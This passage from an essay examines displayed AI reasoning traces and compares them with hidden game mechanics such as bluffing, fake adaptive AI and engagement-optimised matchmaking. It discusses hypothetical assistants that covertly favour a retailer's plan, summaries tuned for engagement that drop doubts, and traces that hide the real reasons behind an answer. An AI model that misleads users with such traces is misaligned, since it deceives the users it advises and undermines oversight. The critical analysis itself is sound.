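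Compared with showing no thinking, the supportive version made the chatbot seem warmer, more empathetic and more emotionally responsive. The expertise version raised understanding and trust. The differences in competence and in wanting to talk again were small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment neither shows nor rules out that these displays bring people back. The two groups that saw thinking gave higher ratings on the question about talking again, which comes closest to measuring engagement. A company with hundreds of millions of users could detect a much smaller difference than this experiment could.

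The group that saw no thinking also had no five-second panel to wait for, and the pause itself may have made the chatbot seem more attentive. But both kinds of thinking came with the same pause, and the supportive kind scored ten points higher than the other on emotional responsiveness, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Some participants drew false conclusions from the display. One person who saw the expertise version thought it confirmed that the information was "based on what it considered reliable sources", but the advice came from the same prompt as everyone else's, which didn't mention sources. Another gained confidence because the chatbot "was really processing before responding", although the panel stayed up for five seconds for every problem.

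Other people found the supportive thinking patronising or fake, or were disappointed when impressive thinking led to a basic suggestion. Cox and colleagues propose adapting the thinking to the conversation. That might make a display more agreeable, but users would learn nothing more about how the model arrived at its advice.

A provider's own records would show whether it had tuned a display in this way. They would include the versions it compared, the measure it used to choose between them, and any checks of how well users judged the answers. Outsiders could ask the same question from many accounts on the same day and look for consistent differences in the display. Those differences would show that the company was running a test, but not how it measured success.

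### Advertising and other commercial instructions

ChatGPT has carried advertising since early 2026. By the end of August, ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, reports that the ads business covers 89 countries and has more than 100,000 advertisers. Ads appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that only 43.4% of eligible users in the United States see ads.

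OpenAI labels the ads in ChatGPT, keeps them separate from the answers, and says that advertising doesn't influence those answers. It also uses a separate system to choose the ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several turns and runs the auction for the ad space. If the model that answers never receives the ad, the ad can't directly change that answer or the reasoning behind it.

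Advertising could still affect the display indirectly. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. A conversation comparing products is therefore worth more to OpenAI than one about a poem, and a longer comparison offers more chances to show an ad. A provider that chose its displays by revenue might favour reasoning summaries that prolong the comparison. The phone customer would then see "I haven't looked at family plans yet" instead of "Plan A is $5 cheaper", which would have ended the conversation.

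OpenAI has also started to sell ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it was testing ads in the processing time between prompts. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows them on screen while ChatGPT generates an image. By 10 November, users were seeing these ads under the headline "Here's an ad while we create your image", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026). The ad disappears once the image is ready.

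Someone waiting for a picture isn't usually reading a reasoning trace, so these ads don't replace an explanation. But reasoning summaries also appear while users wait. If OpenAI extended the ads to questions that need long reasoning, it would have to divide a few seconds of the user's attention between a summary and an ad, and only the ad would earn money.

Companies can also give an assistant commercial instructions directly, as in the example of the phone retailer that favours Plan B. Gorgias has an experimental setting that lets merchants make its sales assistant "educational", "balanced" or "pushy". A shopper who saw "pushy" in the displayed reasoning would know to treat the recommendation with caution, so the merchant would probably prefer the reasoning to talk about finding the best match for the shopper's needs. According to Geo News, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents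 with selected US advertisers in September. A sponsor that could write an agent's instructions could steer its recommendations as the phone retailer does.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labelling the ads doesn't solve the problem, because users without access to the training data or fine-tuning can't check whether answers subtly favour one product over another.

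Outside researchers can run a partial test because the more expensive plans carry no ads. They could put the same shopping questions to many free and paid accounts, using the same model, and compare both the recommendations and the reasoning summaries. If the free accounts consistently favoured advertisers more, that would be hard to explain innocently. The test would miss a bias that training had introduced for everyone. Developers can run a more controlled version on a model they access through its programming interface, by adding and removing an instruction to favour Plan B and checking whether the summary ever mentions that instruction.

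### Leaving things out of the summary

A provider can also make a display more appealing by cutting true statements from it. Suppose the trace about phone plans contains the calculation, a doubt about whether the customer's 12 GB includes streaming, and a note that the plans cost the same at 13 GB. The provider tries two sets of instructions for its summariser, one that keeps the doubt and one that drops it. Customers who see the doubt leave to check their old bills, and some don't come back that day. If the provider picks the instructions with the higher return rate, the doubt disappears from the summary even though nobody at the company decided to hide it.

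Users would probably not miss what a summary leaves out. In the law school study, summaries raised trust without helping people solve more problems, so people's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it improves their judgement. A summariser tuned for confidence would also tend to remove the inconsistencies that helped readers resist wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study.

This argument rests on incentives, not on measurements of commercial summaries. An auditor with access to raw traces could test it with the same kind of count as for hints, by counting the doubts and commercial instructions that the summaries omit. Any short summary omits something, so the auditor would also need a comparison, such as summaries of the same length from a model told only to be accurate. If the provider's summaries omitted many more doubts than these did, length alone couldn't explain the difference.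 The provider's test records could then show whether return rates had contributed to it.

### What OpenAI says in reply

OpenAI wants people to use ChatGPT when it helps them and to leave it alone otherwise, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*. In the advertising principles it published in January 2026, the company says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

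An auditor can check the promise about time against the measures in the company's tests, which makes it more useful than a general promise to serve users. But it covers only one kind of engagement. Meta's researchers measure whether users come back, and the GPT-4o update went wrong by giving too much weight to users' approval. A company could keep its promise about time spent and still choose the reasoning display that brings the most people back.

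OpenAI has little reason to prolong a subscriber's conversations, because a subscriber who asks ten questions a month pays the same as one who asks a thousand and costs much less to serve. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a Plus or Pro subscription in October 2025, so this applied to about 4% of them at the time. Developers, by contrast, pay according to use and are billed for the reasoning, so OpenAI earns more from them when conversations or reasoning are longer.

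Subscribers also have to feel that the service is worth renewing. In their experiments, Buell and Norton based the value score on four questions, including how much people would be willing to pay for the service. Visible effort could therefore help sell subscriptions even if it never lengthened a conversation.

The cost of heavy use restrains companies from encouraging it. OpenAI says that keeping the Free and Go plans fast and reliable takes significant infrastructure, which ads help to fund. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, which makes sense if messages without ads cost OpenAI money. Ad revenue can cover part of the cost of an extra message from a free user, or even make it profitable, so advertising weakens the restraint for people who don't pay.

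For now, ad revenue per user is small. Revenue of $1 billion a year across more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar per person, although the average must be higher among people who see ads. By comparison, a Go subscription in the United States costs $96 a year, or $8 a month. The gap may narrow, since New Street Research expects the number of commercial chats on ChatGPT to grow about eightfold by 2030, according to Digiday.

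At these prices, OpenAI gains far more when a free user subscribes than when the same user sends a few more messages. It therefore has a reason to display reasoning in ways that make the assistant seem worth paying for. A clear calculation could convince a customer who used it to avoid the wrong phone contract. A warm summary might also convince them, and would be less likely to expose a mistake.

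## Why games conceal their decision logic, and when players accept it

Game designers also hide how their software makes decisions, and players mostly enjoy the result. A provider could fairly ask why an assistant should have to show its reasoning if a game doesn't. The answer depends largely on the purpose of the concealment. A poker player who happily accepts an opponent's bluff can still object if the casino hides the clocks. Similarly, players may accept a hidden rule that makes a fight feel dangerous but object to one that a games company hides to keep them playing or paying.

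### What a poker player has to hide

Suppose Ada and Ben are in the last round of a poker hand, with $100 in the pot. Ada bets another $100. She has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Ben has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. If he calls, he risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus Ada's bet.

Let *b* be the share of Ada's bets that are bluffs. Each time Ben calls, he can expect to make, in dollars:

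200 × *b* − 100 × (1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

This is zero when *b* is one third. If Ada bluffs more often than that, Ben should always call, and if she bluffs less often, he should always fold. At one in three, he wins $200 once and loses $100 twice in every three calls on average, so he does equally well whether he calls or folds.

Ada then makes $100 per bet on average, whatever Ben does. If he folds, she wins the $100 pot. If he calls, she wins $200 on two of every three bets and loses $100 on the other, which also averages $100.

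Now suppose Ben can read Ada's reasoning. He folds when she is strong and calls when she is bluffing, so every bluff costs her $100. Her best option is to stop bluffing and give up the pot when she has nothing. Out of every three hands she would have bet on before, she now wins $100 twice and nothing once, or about $67 per hand on average. Showing her reasoning costs her a third of her winnings, and Ben gets that money.

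Ada can safely reveal her general strategy, though, as long as she hides whether a particular bet is a bluff. If she announces that a third of her bets are bluffs, and chooses which ones at random, Ben still can't profit from the information.

An assistant negotiating a phone contract for a customer is in Ada's position too, and should hide from the retailer the highest price the customer would pay. It has no such reason to hide its tactics from the customer, just as Ada has no reason to hide her cards from a coach standing behind her. Similarly, the ordinary user is not an opponent of a provider that hides reasoning traces to prevent distillation.

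### Helping players without telling them

Designers of single-player games hide a good deal from players, even though they aren't trying to beat them. A *hidden mechanic* is a rule that affects play and that designers deliberately keep from the player. In 2017, the game designer Jennifer Scheurle asked on Twitter for examples of hidden mechanics that give players a particular feeling. *Appreciating the magic (and power) of hidden game mechanics* (Wawro, 2018) describes the talk she based on the replies at the Game Developers Conference the following year.

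One of Scheurle's examples was the health bar in *Assassin's Creed*. According to game director Ashraf Ismail, the bar's last block refills faster during combat than any other. Scheurle explained that this makes players feel they are escaping "by the skin of their teeth".

A designer could produce a similar feeling by making the last stretch of a health bar worth more than it looks. For example, a bar could have ten equal blocks, with the first nine absorbing 10 points of damage each and the last absorbing 30. A player with one block left would think they had 10% of their health when they had 25%. If each blow did 10 points of damage, they would survive two blows that they expected to kill them.

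Other hidden mechanics forgive small errors or give players time to react. In *BioShock*, an enemy's first shot always misses. In platform games such as *Rayman*, players can still jump for a moment after running off a ledge. *Uncharted 4* tracks how fast the player moves through a collapsing landscape and adjusts the scene's speed so that slow and fast players both reach the next piece of story on cue.

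These tricks work partly because players don't know about them. A player who knows that the first shot always misses can walk into the open and use that shot to locate the enemy. The shot still gives them time to react, but it no longer frightens them.

*Hi Octane*, a racing game from 1995, resembles a misleading reasoning summary more closely. It displayed statistics for its vehicles, which included a big truck and a speedy hover-car, but according to Alex Trowers, one of its designers, they all handled exactly the same. The display supported a false belief about how the software worked. Players who compared the figures before choosing wasted their time but lost nothing else, because no vehicle was worse than another.

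*BioShock* also had a system that removed supplies from the world when players had plenty and added more of whatever they were short of. According to the writer Paul Hellquist, it often gave them in-game money instead of the supplies they lacked, to push them towards the game's vending machines. If the machines had taken real money, the same rule would have been a sales technique.

Scheurle found that many players were a bit shocked to learn how their favourite games worked, while developers were keen to share their tricks. She thought designers should be ready to explain their work to players "even if it causes conflict". She also told Denzer, in *ArenaNet Lead Designer Jennifer Scheurle talks hidden game design & transparency*, that designers had no words for some of these practices, even though they appear in games more than 25 years old. Players can therefore hardly have agreed to each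 practice, and at most have agreed in general to let a game create illusions.

### An adaptive AI that wasn't there

Many games adjust their difficulty to the player. As *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) explains, the software measures a signal such as the player's success rate, compares it with a target, and changes the game to close the gap. For example, the zombie game *Left 4 Dead* varies the number of enemies according to signs of stress in the player. Players rarely see this, so they have to take the designers' word that it is happening.

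In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) tested what happens when people are falsely told that a game contains adaptive AI that will shape the world to match their skills. The game was *Don't Starve*, in which players gather objects and survive monsters on a randomly generated map.

In the first experiment, 21 students each played two 20-minute sessions. The researchers described one as having adaptive AI and the other as having standard AI, and varied the order. After each session, the students filled in a questionnaire that measured their immersion, or absorption in the game, out of 155. The average score was 119.9 for the "adaptive" session and 111.9 for the standard one.

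Because everyone compared two sessions, they may have looked for a difference or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the second experiment, 40 people played one session each, and only half heard about the adaptive AI. That half averaged 124.2 for immersion, compared with 116.0 for the others. They were also more likely to agree that the game changed when they did too well or too badly (3.2 on a five-point scale, against 1.9).

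Players thought the AI was responsible for whatever the random map had given them. One thought it "put me into a safer environment", and another decided it was there "to make me adapt fast or die". In the first experiment, 11 people found the "adaptive" session harder and 10 found it easier.

Some of the other results are less consistent. Denisova and Cairns report that everyone in the first experiment ended up convinced, but only ten people said the game had learned from them, and five said it hadn't. They also write that the informed group in the second experiment enjoyed the game more, but the averages they give show the opposite (4.25 against 4.60). The finding about immersion is the most reliable, though it comes from small groups of mostly regular players.

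These players felt more absorbed because the instructions described a decision process that the game didn't have, much as invented "thinking" made Cox and colleagues' chatbot seem more empathetic. A user's impression that visible reasoning improved an answer therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was real.

### What happens when designers explain

If just believing that a game adapts can improve the experience, a detailed explanation might spoil it. *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2019) tested this with games that really adapted for half of the players.

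In one experiment, 120 people had 90 seconds to shoot as many zombie toys as they could. For half of them, the clock ran slower when they were doing badly and faster when they were doing well, by amounts too small to notice. The researchers told a third of the players nothing about the clock, a third that it adapted to them, and a third exactly how it adapted, whether or not their clock actually did.

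People who heard the full explanation were more immersed than people who heard nothing. The researchers had expected the opposite, because players might doubt that the adjustment was fair or lose interest once the mystery was gone. The adaptive clock also raised immersion, with no sign that either effect depended on the other.

The explanation changed how some people played. A few tried to get more time by shooting faster. Players who knew only that the clock adapted scored 408 points on average, compared with 336 for players who had heard nothing.

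The other experiment used a longer game, in which 60 people collected sweets while avoiding monsters. For half of them, each level became easier or harder depending on how they had done on the last one. The researchers thought the benefit of hearing about this might wear off, but it was as clear after 20 minutes as after ten. However, the experiment covered only one sitting, and players who spend months with a game have more chances to notice that a description is false.

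An explanation can also give too little detail. In *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency on User Experience and Physiological Responses*, Hossain, Clapp and Novak (2025) had 93 people do a computer task that adapted to their psychological state. Everyone spent 16 minutes with no explanation of the changes, then 16 more with a low, medium or high level of explanation. Those who got the low level reported enjoying the task less and feeling less competent than the others. The high level did no better than the medium one. The task wasn't a commercial game, but the results suggest that people want enough detail to understand what the software is doing, and gain little from more.

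The timing of an explanation may also matter. *Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, compared players who knew about adaptive difficulty before they started with players who didn't. Those who knew found the game 15% more challenging. Among competitive players who found out only afterwards, when they could no longer choose to play without help, 22.6% felt that the news diminished their achievement.

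Murphy and Bourazeri's *Transparent and Adaptive Gaming* finds that few researchers have tried to combine adaptive difficulty with explanations of what the software is doing, and warns that hidden adjustments can frustrate players and make a game seem less fair. The few existing experiments suggest that designers often hide adaptive difficulty when they could explain it with little downside. They don't show the same for tricks that depend on surprise, such as the first shot that always misses.

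### Matching players so that they stay

In an online game, a hidden adjustment that helps one player can hurt another. *Matchmaking* software decides who plays whom, usually by pairing people of similar skill. *EOMM*, short for "engagement optimized matchmaking" (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), proposed pairing them so that as many as possible keep playing. (This Chen is not one of the two whose experiments on reasoning appear above.) Four of the seven researchers worked for the games publisher Electronic Arts (EA), and the others were at universities.

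The researchers started from *churn risk*, the chance that a player stops playing for a given period after a match. In one of EA's games, the risk of stopping for seven days varied a good deal with the player's last three results. The table is based on the assumption that the researchers listed the oldest result first.

| Last three results | Stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6% to 2.7% |
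| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Three other sequences carried the same low risk of a player stopping as two losses followed by a win: draw, loss, win; loss, draw, win; and three draws. A player on a winning streak was more likely to stop than one who had just won after two losses.

The software estimates, for every possible pair, the chance that each player will stop after the match. It then chooses the set of pairs that minimises:

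the sum, over all pairs (*i*, *j*), of *c*(*i*, *j*) + *c*(*j*, *i*)

Here *c*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that player *i* stops after playing *j*. The software estimates it by averaging *i*'s risk of stopping after a win, a loss and a draw, weighted by how likely each result is against *j*.

Suppose four players are waiting for a match. Ana and Ben are strong and have each just lost twice. Cara and Dev are weak and have each just won twice. Equal players beat each other half the time, a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time, and there are no draws. The players and their chances of winning are invented, but the risks come from the table above, which gives 2.7% for a win after two losses.

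| Pairing | Risk for Ana and Ben, each | Risk for Cara and Dev, each | Sum for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cara–Dev | 3.90% | 4.30% | 16.40% |
| Ana–Cara and Ben–Dev | 3.18% | 4.66% | 15.68% |

In the second row, Ana's risk is 0.8 × 2.7% + 0.2 × 5.1% = 3.18%. (Pairing Ana with Dev and Ben with Cara gives the same sum.) The first pairing is fairer, but the software would choose the second, because winning lowers Ana's and Ben's risk of stopping more than losing raises Cara's and Dev's. Across 10,000 such groups, 72 fewer players out of 40,000 would stop playing. Cara and Dev would lose four matches in five and probably blame their own play.

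Chen and colleagues identify a condition under which fair matches are also best for retention. If a player's risk of quitting depends only on the result of the next match, and fewer players quit when both draw than when one wins and the other loses, the company should match players of equal skill, assuming they draw more often. But in EA's data, about 20% of matches were draws regardless of the difference in skill, so this reason for fairness wouldn't apply to that game.

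Chen and colleagues report testing the method in a simulation. They took skills and playing histories from 36.9 million real matches, put between 100 and 500 simulated players in a pool, paired them, and recorded how many would play again within eight hours. With 500 players, the new method kept 261.2 on average, compared with 259.2 for matching by skill and 259.7 for matching at random. Across the four larger pools, it kept about 0.7% more players than matching by skill. The researchers calculate that this advantage would grow to 15% over 20 rounds, but they simulated only single rounds, each with a fresh pool.

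With 100 players, matching by skill did better than the new method, at 52.5 against 51.9. That is odd, because the new method picks the pairs with the lowest predicted risk, and the simulation used the same predictions to decide who left.

Because the simulation used the same predictions twice, it also couldn't show whether those predictions were right about people. Someone who stops after three losses may stop because of the losses, or may have lost because they were tired and about to stop anyway, in which case an easier opponent wouldn't keep them playing. Only a trial with real players could distinguish these explanations, and the researchers don't report one.

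The paper is therefore good evidence that people inside a large games company thought the method practical, but it doesn't show whether EA or anyone else has used it in a live game. The company's records could show that, but players can't tell from experience, because a run of strong opponents can also come from chance or from a poor estimate of their skill. The researchers add that a company could set the software to maximise other things, such as time in the game "or even spending".

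### Five differences between a game and an assistant

The table compares three practices from games with the phone retailer's assistant, which has a hidden instruction to favour Plan B.

| | Poker bluff | First shot always misses | Matching for retention | Hidden instruction to favour Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user agree to be fooled? | Yes | To illusions in general | No | No |
| Are the two sides opponents? | Yes, and both know it | No | The players are, but they don't expect the company to be | Yes, but the user doesn't know it |
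| Do the effects leave the game? | Only the stakes that both accepted | Barely | Yes, in time and perhaps money | Yes, in the monthly bill |
| Who gains? | Whoever plays better | The player, and the company if the game sells | The company and some players | The retailer |
| Would it survive disclosure? | The strategy would, the hand wouldn't | Mostly, with some loss of tension | Doubtful | No |

Consent to play a game is real but limited. Guo (2026), in *Arknights*, draws on two ideas that help show where the limit lies. Johan Huizinga's "magic circle" is the temporary world with its own rules that people enter when they play. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen adds that players take on a goal they wouldn't otherwise care about, such as winning a race, and pursue it seriously while remaining free to walk away. Someone playing late at night therefore has two sets of interests. As a player, they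 want to win the next match, but as a person with work in the morning, they may want to stop.

When a game secretly makes an enemy's first shot miss, it affects the player's fight. Matchmaking for retention is designed to influence the player's decision to stop playing, which is outside the magic circle of the game. That is a better reason to object to such matchmaking than secrecy alone, since the missed shot is secret too.

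Guo describes the fictional AI in the mobile game *Arknights* as offering "usable but unverifiable" explanations, which the player can act on without being able to establish what caused what. In Guo's reading, which rests on close analysis of the game and not on data from players, working out how far to trust this AI is part of playing. A phone customer who gets such advice about a contract hasn't entered a game's magic circle, and pays the bill if the advice is wrong.

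A company can disclose a rule without revealing each use of it. Ada could announce how often she bluffs. A game's settings could mention that enemies sometimes give the player a chance, without marking the shots that will miss. If EA chooses some opponents to keep players playing, it could tell them so and let them decide whether to accept it. None of these experiments tested whether players would accept such a rule once they knew about it.

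A practice can also be harmful even if it still works after people are told about it. Gamblers keep playing slot machines when they know that the odds favour the house. Telling the guest of honour about a surprise party beforehand would spoil it, though few object when they find out. For practices that need temporary secrecy, it is more useful to ask whether people would mind when they learned the truth. Some would mind even well-meant help, as the competitive players in the Finnish thesis did.

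### A tutor, a suspect, a companion and a shop

Some assistants have enough in common with games that one could argue for or against the comparison. Suppose a student asks a maths tutor to solve an equation. The tutor has already worked out the solution in its reasoning trace, but gives only a hint. This doesn't deceive the student as long as the tutor is open about holding the solution back. The lesson differs from a game because the tutor and student aren't opponents and the effects are meant to last. The tutor can also show all of its working once the student has finished, so the concealment is only temporary.

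A tutor that timed its hints to keep the student in the app would be harder to defend. According to *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, designers of adaptive difficulty aimed more at engagement and satisfaction than at lasting competence, and its examples include ALEKS, an educational system. Chen and colleagues suggest one-to-one tutoring as another use for their matchmaking method. A tutor aimed at engagement might keep a student on pleasantly difficult problems long after they were ready to move on, and each hint could still look sensible on the screen. A later test, taken without the tutor, would be a better check than the tutor's displayed reasoning.

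Someone who asks an assistant to play a suspect in a murder mystery has asked it to lie to them. Showing the assistant's reasoning could reveal the murderer and ruin the story. The user has consented to being deceived almost as clearly as a poker player has, but only within the story. If they break off to ask whether a medicine the suspect mentioned is safe with alcohol, they need the assistant's honest advice and reasons, because the answer could affect their health. A question such as "Are you telling me the truth?" could be meant for either the suspect or the assistant, so the assistant may have to ask which.

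A companion app can extend a role-play over months. Users know that the character is software, and they may want it to behave as if it had feelings. But the role-play has no set ending, and it can affect their sleep, friendships and spending. Suppose a user says goodnight and the character replies that it gets lonely when they leave. If the user asked for an affectionate character, the line may be part of the fiction. If the company favours such lines because they keep people talking for another 20 minutes, it is trying to influence the user's decision to stop, as games do with retention matchmaking.

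The user can't tell which it is from the line itself. The trace may not show the real reason, though the company's test records might.

A lonely person might enjoy a character's warmth while knowing that the company profits from it, just as players in Denisova and Cairns's study stayed immersed after they learned how the clock worked. But those players spent at most 20 minutes in a game that was adjusting itself to their skill. Their reaction is weak evidence of how someone would react to learning, after a year, that a company chose a character's affection for its effect on subscriptions.

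A shopping assistant is hard to classify because shops and customers are opponents over price. The shop can therefore hide its largest discount, much as Ada hides her cards.

The hidden preference for Plan B is different because the assistant is acting as an adviser. A customer who asks which plan suits 12 GB a month and gets an adviser's answer has no reason to bargain or check the sums, whereas in poker Ben knows that Ada wants his money. The customer might accept a sales pitch for Plan B if the assistant introduced it as one, and could then compare the $40 with the $35.

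## The arguments for and against display

A retailer whose AI assistant passes off a sales pitch as advice wrongs its customer, and showing the customer the assistant's reasoning seems the natural remedy. Supporters can argue that this respects the customer's autonomy, that manipulation is wrong, or that misconduct needs to be caught. A serious argument against it is that people who must explain themselves to outsiders start giving whatever reasons outsiders will accept.

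### What an adviser owes

The argument from autonomy concerns people's right to make up their own minds, including about whose advice to follow.

1. Anyone who gives advice owes the person relying on it the reasons that bear on whether to rely on it.
2. People rely on assistants for advice.
3. They can get those reasons only by seeing how the assistant reasoned.
4. Providers therefore owe users a display of the reasoning.

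Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe autonomy, the value behind premise 1. Because nobody decides free of outside influence, they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in calling an autonomous person "part author" of their own life. A decision is a person's own when they treat their own reasons as decisive. A customer who picks Plan A because it costs $5 less has such a reason, while one who picks it because the assistant said so is acting on somebody else's reasons without knowing what they are.

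Yet people often rely on advice they can't fully follow, and they don't lose control of their lives. Few people ask a pharmacist to explain the chemistry of a tablet. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen (2021) draws on Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone fully means giving them discretion to handle things we couldn't have foreseen. He adds that this lets us use skill and understanding beyond our own. Someone who refused all advice they couldn't follow step by step would have only their own knowledge to go on.

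That is a good reply to anyone who thinks advisers owe *all* their reasons, but it only slightly weakens premise 1, which covers just the reasons that bear on whether to rely on the advice. For example, the pharmacist doesn't have to explain the chemistry but should mention earning a commission on the tablets.

Premise 2 is true of only some uses. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants a name, not grounds for a decision, and many people in the law school study treated the model simply as a source of answers. An adviser can still owe people an explanation even if they choose not to read it.

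The argument goes wrong at premise 3. A mathematician may think of a proof in the bath after weeks of false starts, but readers can check the proof line by line without knowing how it was found. Similarly, anyone with the tariff can check the sum that makes Plan A $5 cheaper, even if the model didn't use that sum to reach Plan A. An after-the-fact explanation can therefore give the customer a good reason to accept the answer, even if it reveals little about the model.

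A defender of premise 3 can reply that some questions have a case on each side that the customer can check. Plan B offers unlimited data and no surprise charges, which is also true and easy to confirm. A customer who checks this learns that it is true, but not why the assistant made the case for Plan B instead of Plan A. If the assistant chose its case because of the retailer's instruction, the customer needs to know about that instruction.

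Users also can't check an answer in fields where outsiders can't recognise a good one. Nguyen calls a result that outsiders can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up, a "litmus test". He calls fields without such a test "cognitive islands", and his clearest examples are moral and aesthetic judgement. Advice about whether to leave a job is closer to these than to bridge-building. The user can't verify the conclusion, so they have to judge the adviser, which makes the adviser's reasoning relevant. But a trace that misrepresents that reasoning also does the most harm here, because the user has nothing else to compare it with.

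Users know what they want better than any adviser does. Nguyen makes this point about medicine, where doctors understand the treatments but patients set the goals. If an assistant recommends staying in a job because it assumes that salary matters most to the user, it should state that assumption so the user can correct it.

A provider owes its users a checkable argument for an answer, where one exists, and an account of any assumptions, instructions or interests that helped decide the answer. It could give both in a few lines without showing the model's reasoning trace. The trace is a poor substitute because it may leave out an instruction that influenced the answer, but it is better than nothing when the provider gives neither.

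### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealership whose manager wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she argues that long summer evenings bring more shoppers or offers overtime pay, and coerces them if she threatens their jobs. Either way, they know what she is doing and can take it into account. If she threatens to fire them but lacks the authority, she misleads them about their options, and they may agree to hours they would otherwise have refused.

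Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decision. It needn't involve a falsehood or leave anyone worse off. Suppose your friends know you love martinis, shouldn't drink, and worry about your weight. They share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide to stay sober. This counts as manipulation because you made what felt like your own decision without knowing about their plan. If they had tried to tempt you by waving martinis in front of you, you would have known what they were doing, and giving in would have been your own choice.

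An influence can be open even when people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a packet can guess who put it there and why. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoking, they would rightly feel manipulated. People who read an assistant's reasoning similarly assume it is there to help them understand the answer.

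The argument for display runs as follows.

1. Manipulation is hidden influence, so it ends once the person can see the influence.
2. An assistant that a company has quietly instructed or trained to serve its own ends influences users in a hidden way.
3. Displaying the reasoning brings that influence into the open.
4. Displaying the reasoning therefore ends the manipulation.

Premise 1 has critics. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, victims can undo it by paying attention. The remedy may then be to educate victims instead of disciplining manipulators. Other philosophers cite blatant guilt trips, which many people would call manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has either been coerced by pressure they couldn't resist or acted on a bad reason.

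Klenk proposes a different definition: a person manipulates when they try to influence someone and choose their means for some purpose other than revealing reasons to that person. He gives the example of a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up racial hatred. Voters can see the picture and may know exactly what it is for, but it gives them no reason to vote for the politician.

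The retailer's secret instruction is manipulative on both accounts. They differ on a provider that labels its displayed reasoning "We chose this wording because it keeps people chatting". On the hidden-influence account, the label ends the manipulation. On Klenk's, it doesn't, because the company still chose the wording for its effect. Klenk cites a finding that telling people an ad was personalised didn't significantly change their decisions, which favours his caution in practice.

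Premise 2 is harder to defend when nobody intends to hide the influence. A retailer that marks its preference for Plan B confidential clearly intends to hide it, but a provider that rewards its model for return visits might end up with an assistant that steers people without anyone there deciding to hide anything. Susser and colleagues require that the manipulator intend the influence to be hidden. They soften this by also criticising manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that rewards return visits and never checks what its assistant does to earn them arguably fits that description. Klenk's account covers the case more directly, because it requires no ill will, only indifference to whether the text gives users reasons.

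Klenk and Hancock (2019) raise a different doubt in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to the companion paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). They argue that even if a technology is manipulative, someone would have to show by experiment that its users lose autonomy. The doubt is fair, since researchers who study displayed reasoning have measured trust and accuracy but not autonomy. It affects how serious the harm is more than whether users have a complaint, because people can object to secret steering before anyone has measured its effect on them.

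The weakest of the three premises is that displaying the reasoning brings the influence into the open. A display reveals an influence only if the reasoning shown includes it, and the display itself also influences users. Minnesota, for example, told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, to encourage the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues consider this tactic plausibly manipulative, even though the figure was true, because its purpose may have been hidden. Nutrition labels are different because shoppers know why the labels are there and can use them to decide.

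Klenk separates the decision to be transparent from the choice of how to do it. An organisation might sincerely decide to explain its algorithm, then choose between text and video. Choosing video because people learn more from it is fine, but choosing it to win favour with users makes the explanation manipulative, even though the decision to explain was honest. An AI provider could manipulate users in the same way if it decided on principle to show its assistant's reasoning, but then used whichever wording won a live test.

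Displaying reasoning can make manipulation more persuasive. Suppose the phone retailer's assistant recommends Plan B, the more expensive plan, and shows no reasoning. The customer may wonder why. If the assistant instead displays "Unlimited data means no surprise charges", the customer has an explanation that is true but isn't the real reason for the recommendation. To remove the manipulation, the text would have to mention the retailer's instruction.

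An accurate display might do harm even if no one has a bad motive. Wang argued in 2022 that openness about the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use, leads people to treat its standards as natural and stop questioning them. An assistant that always reasons about monthly cost could likewise teach people that cost is what matters in a phone plan. Klenk replied to Wang that the fault would lie in the scoring system, not in openness about it, and that silence would hardly be better. The same reply works for the assistant, since a customer who sees that it considered only cost can at least ask about coverage.

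### Who would catch misconduct

The argument from accountability doesn't depend on each user benefiting from their own display.

1. When an assistant or its provider misbehaves, the reasoning trace sometimes contains evidence of it.
2. If the trace is on display, somebody will notice the evidence.
3. Somebody who notices can do something about it.
4. Display therefore helps to hold providers to account.

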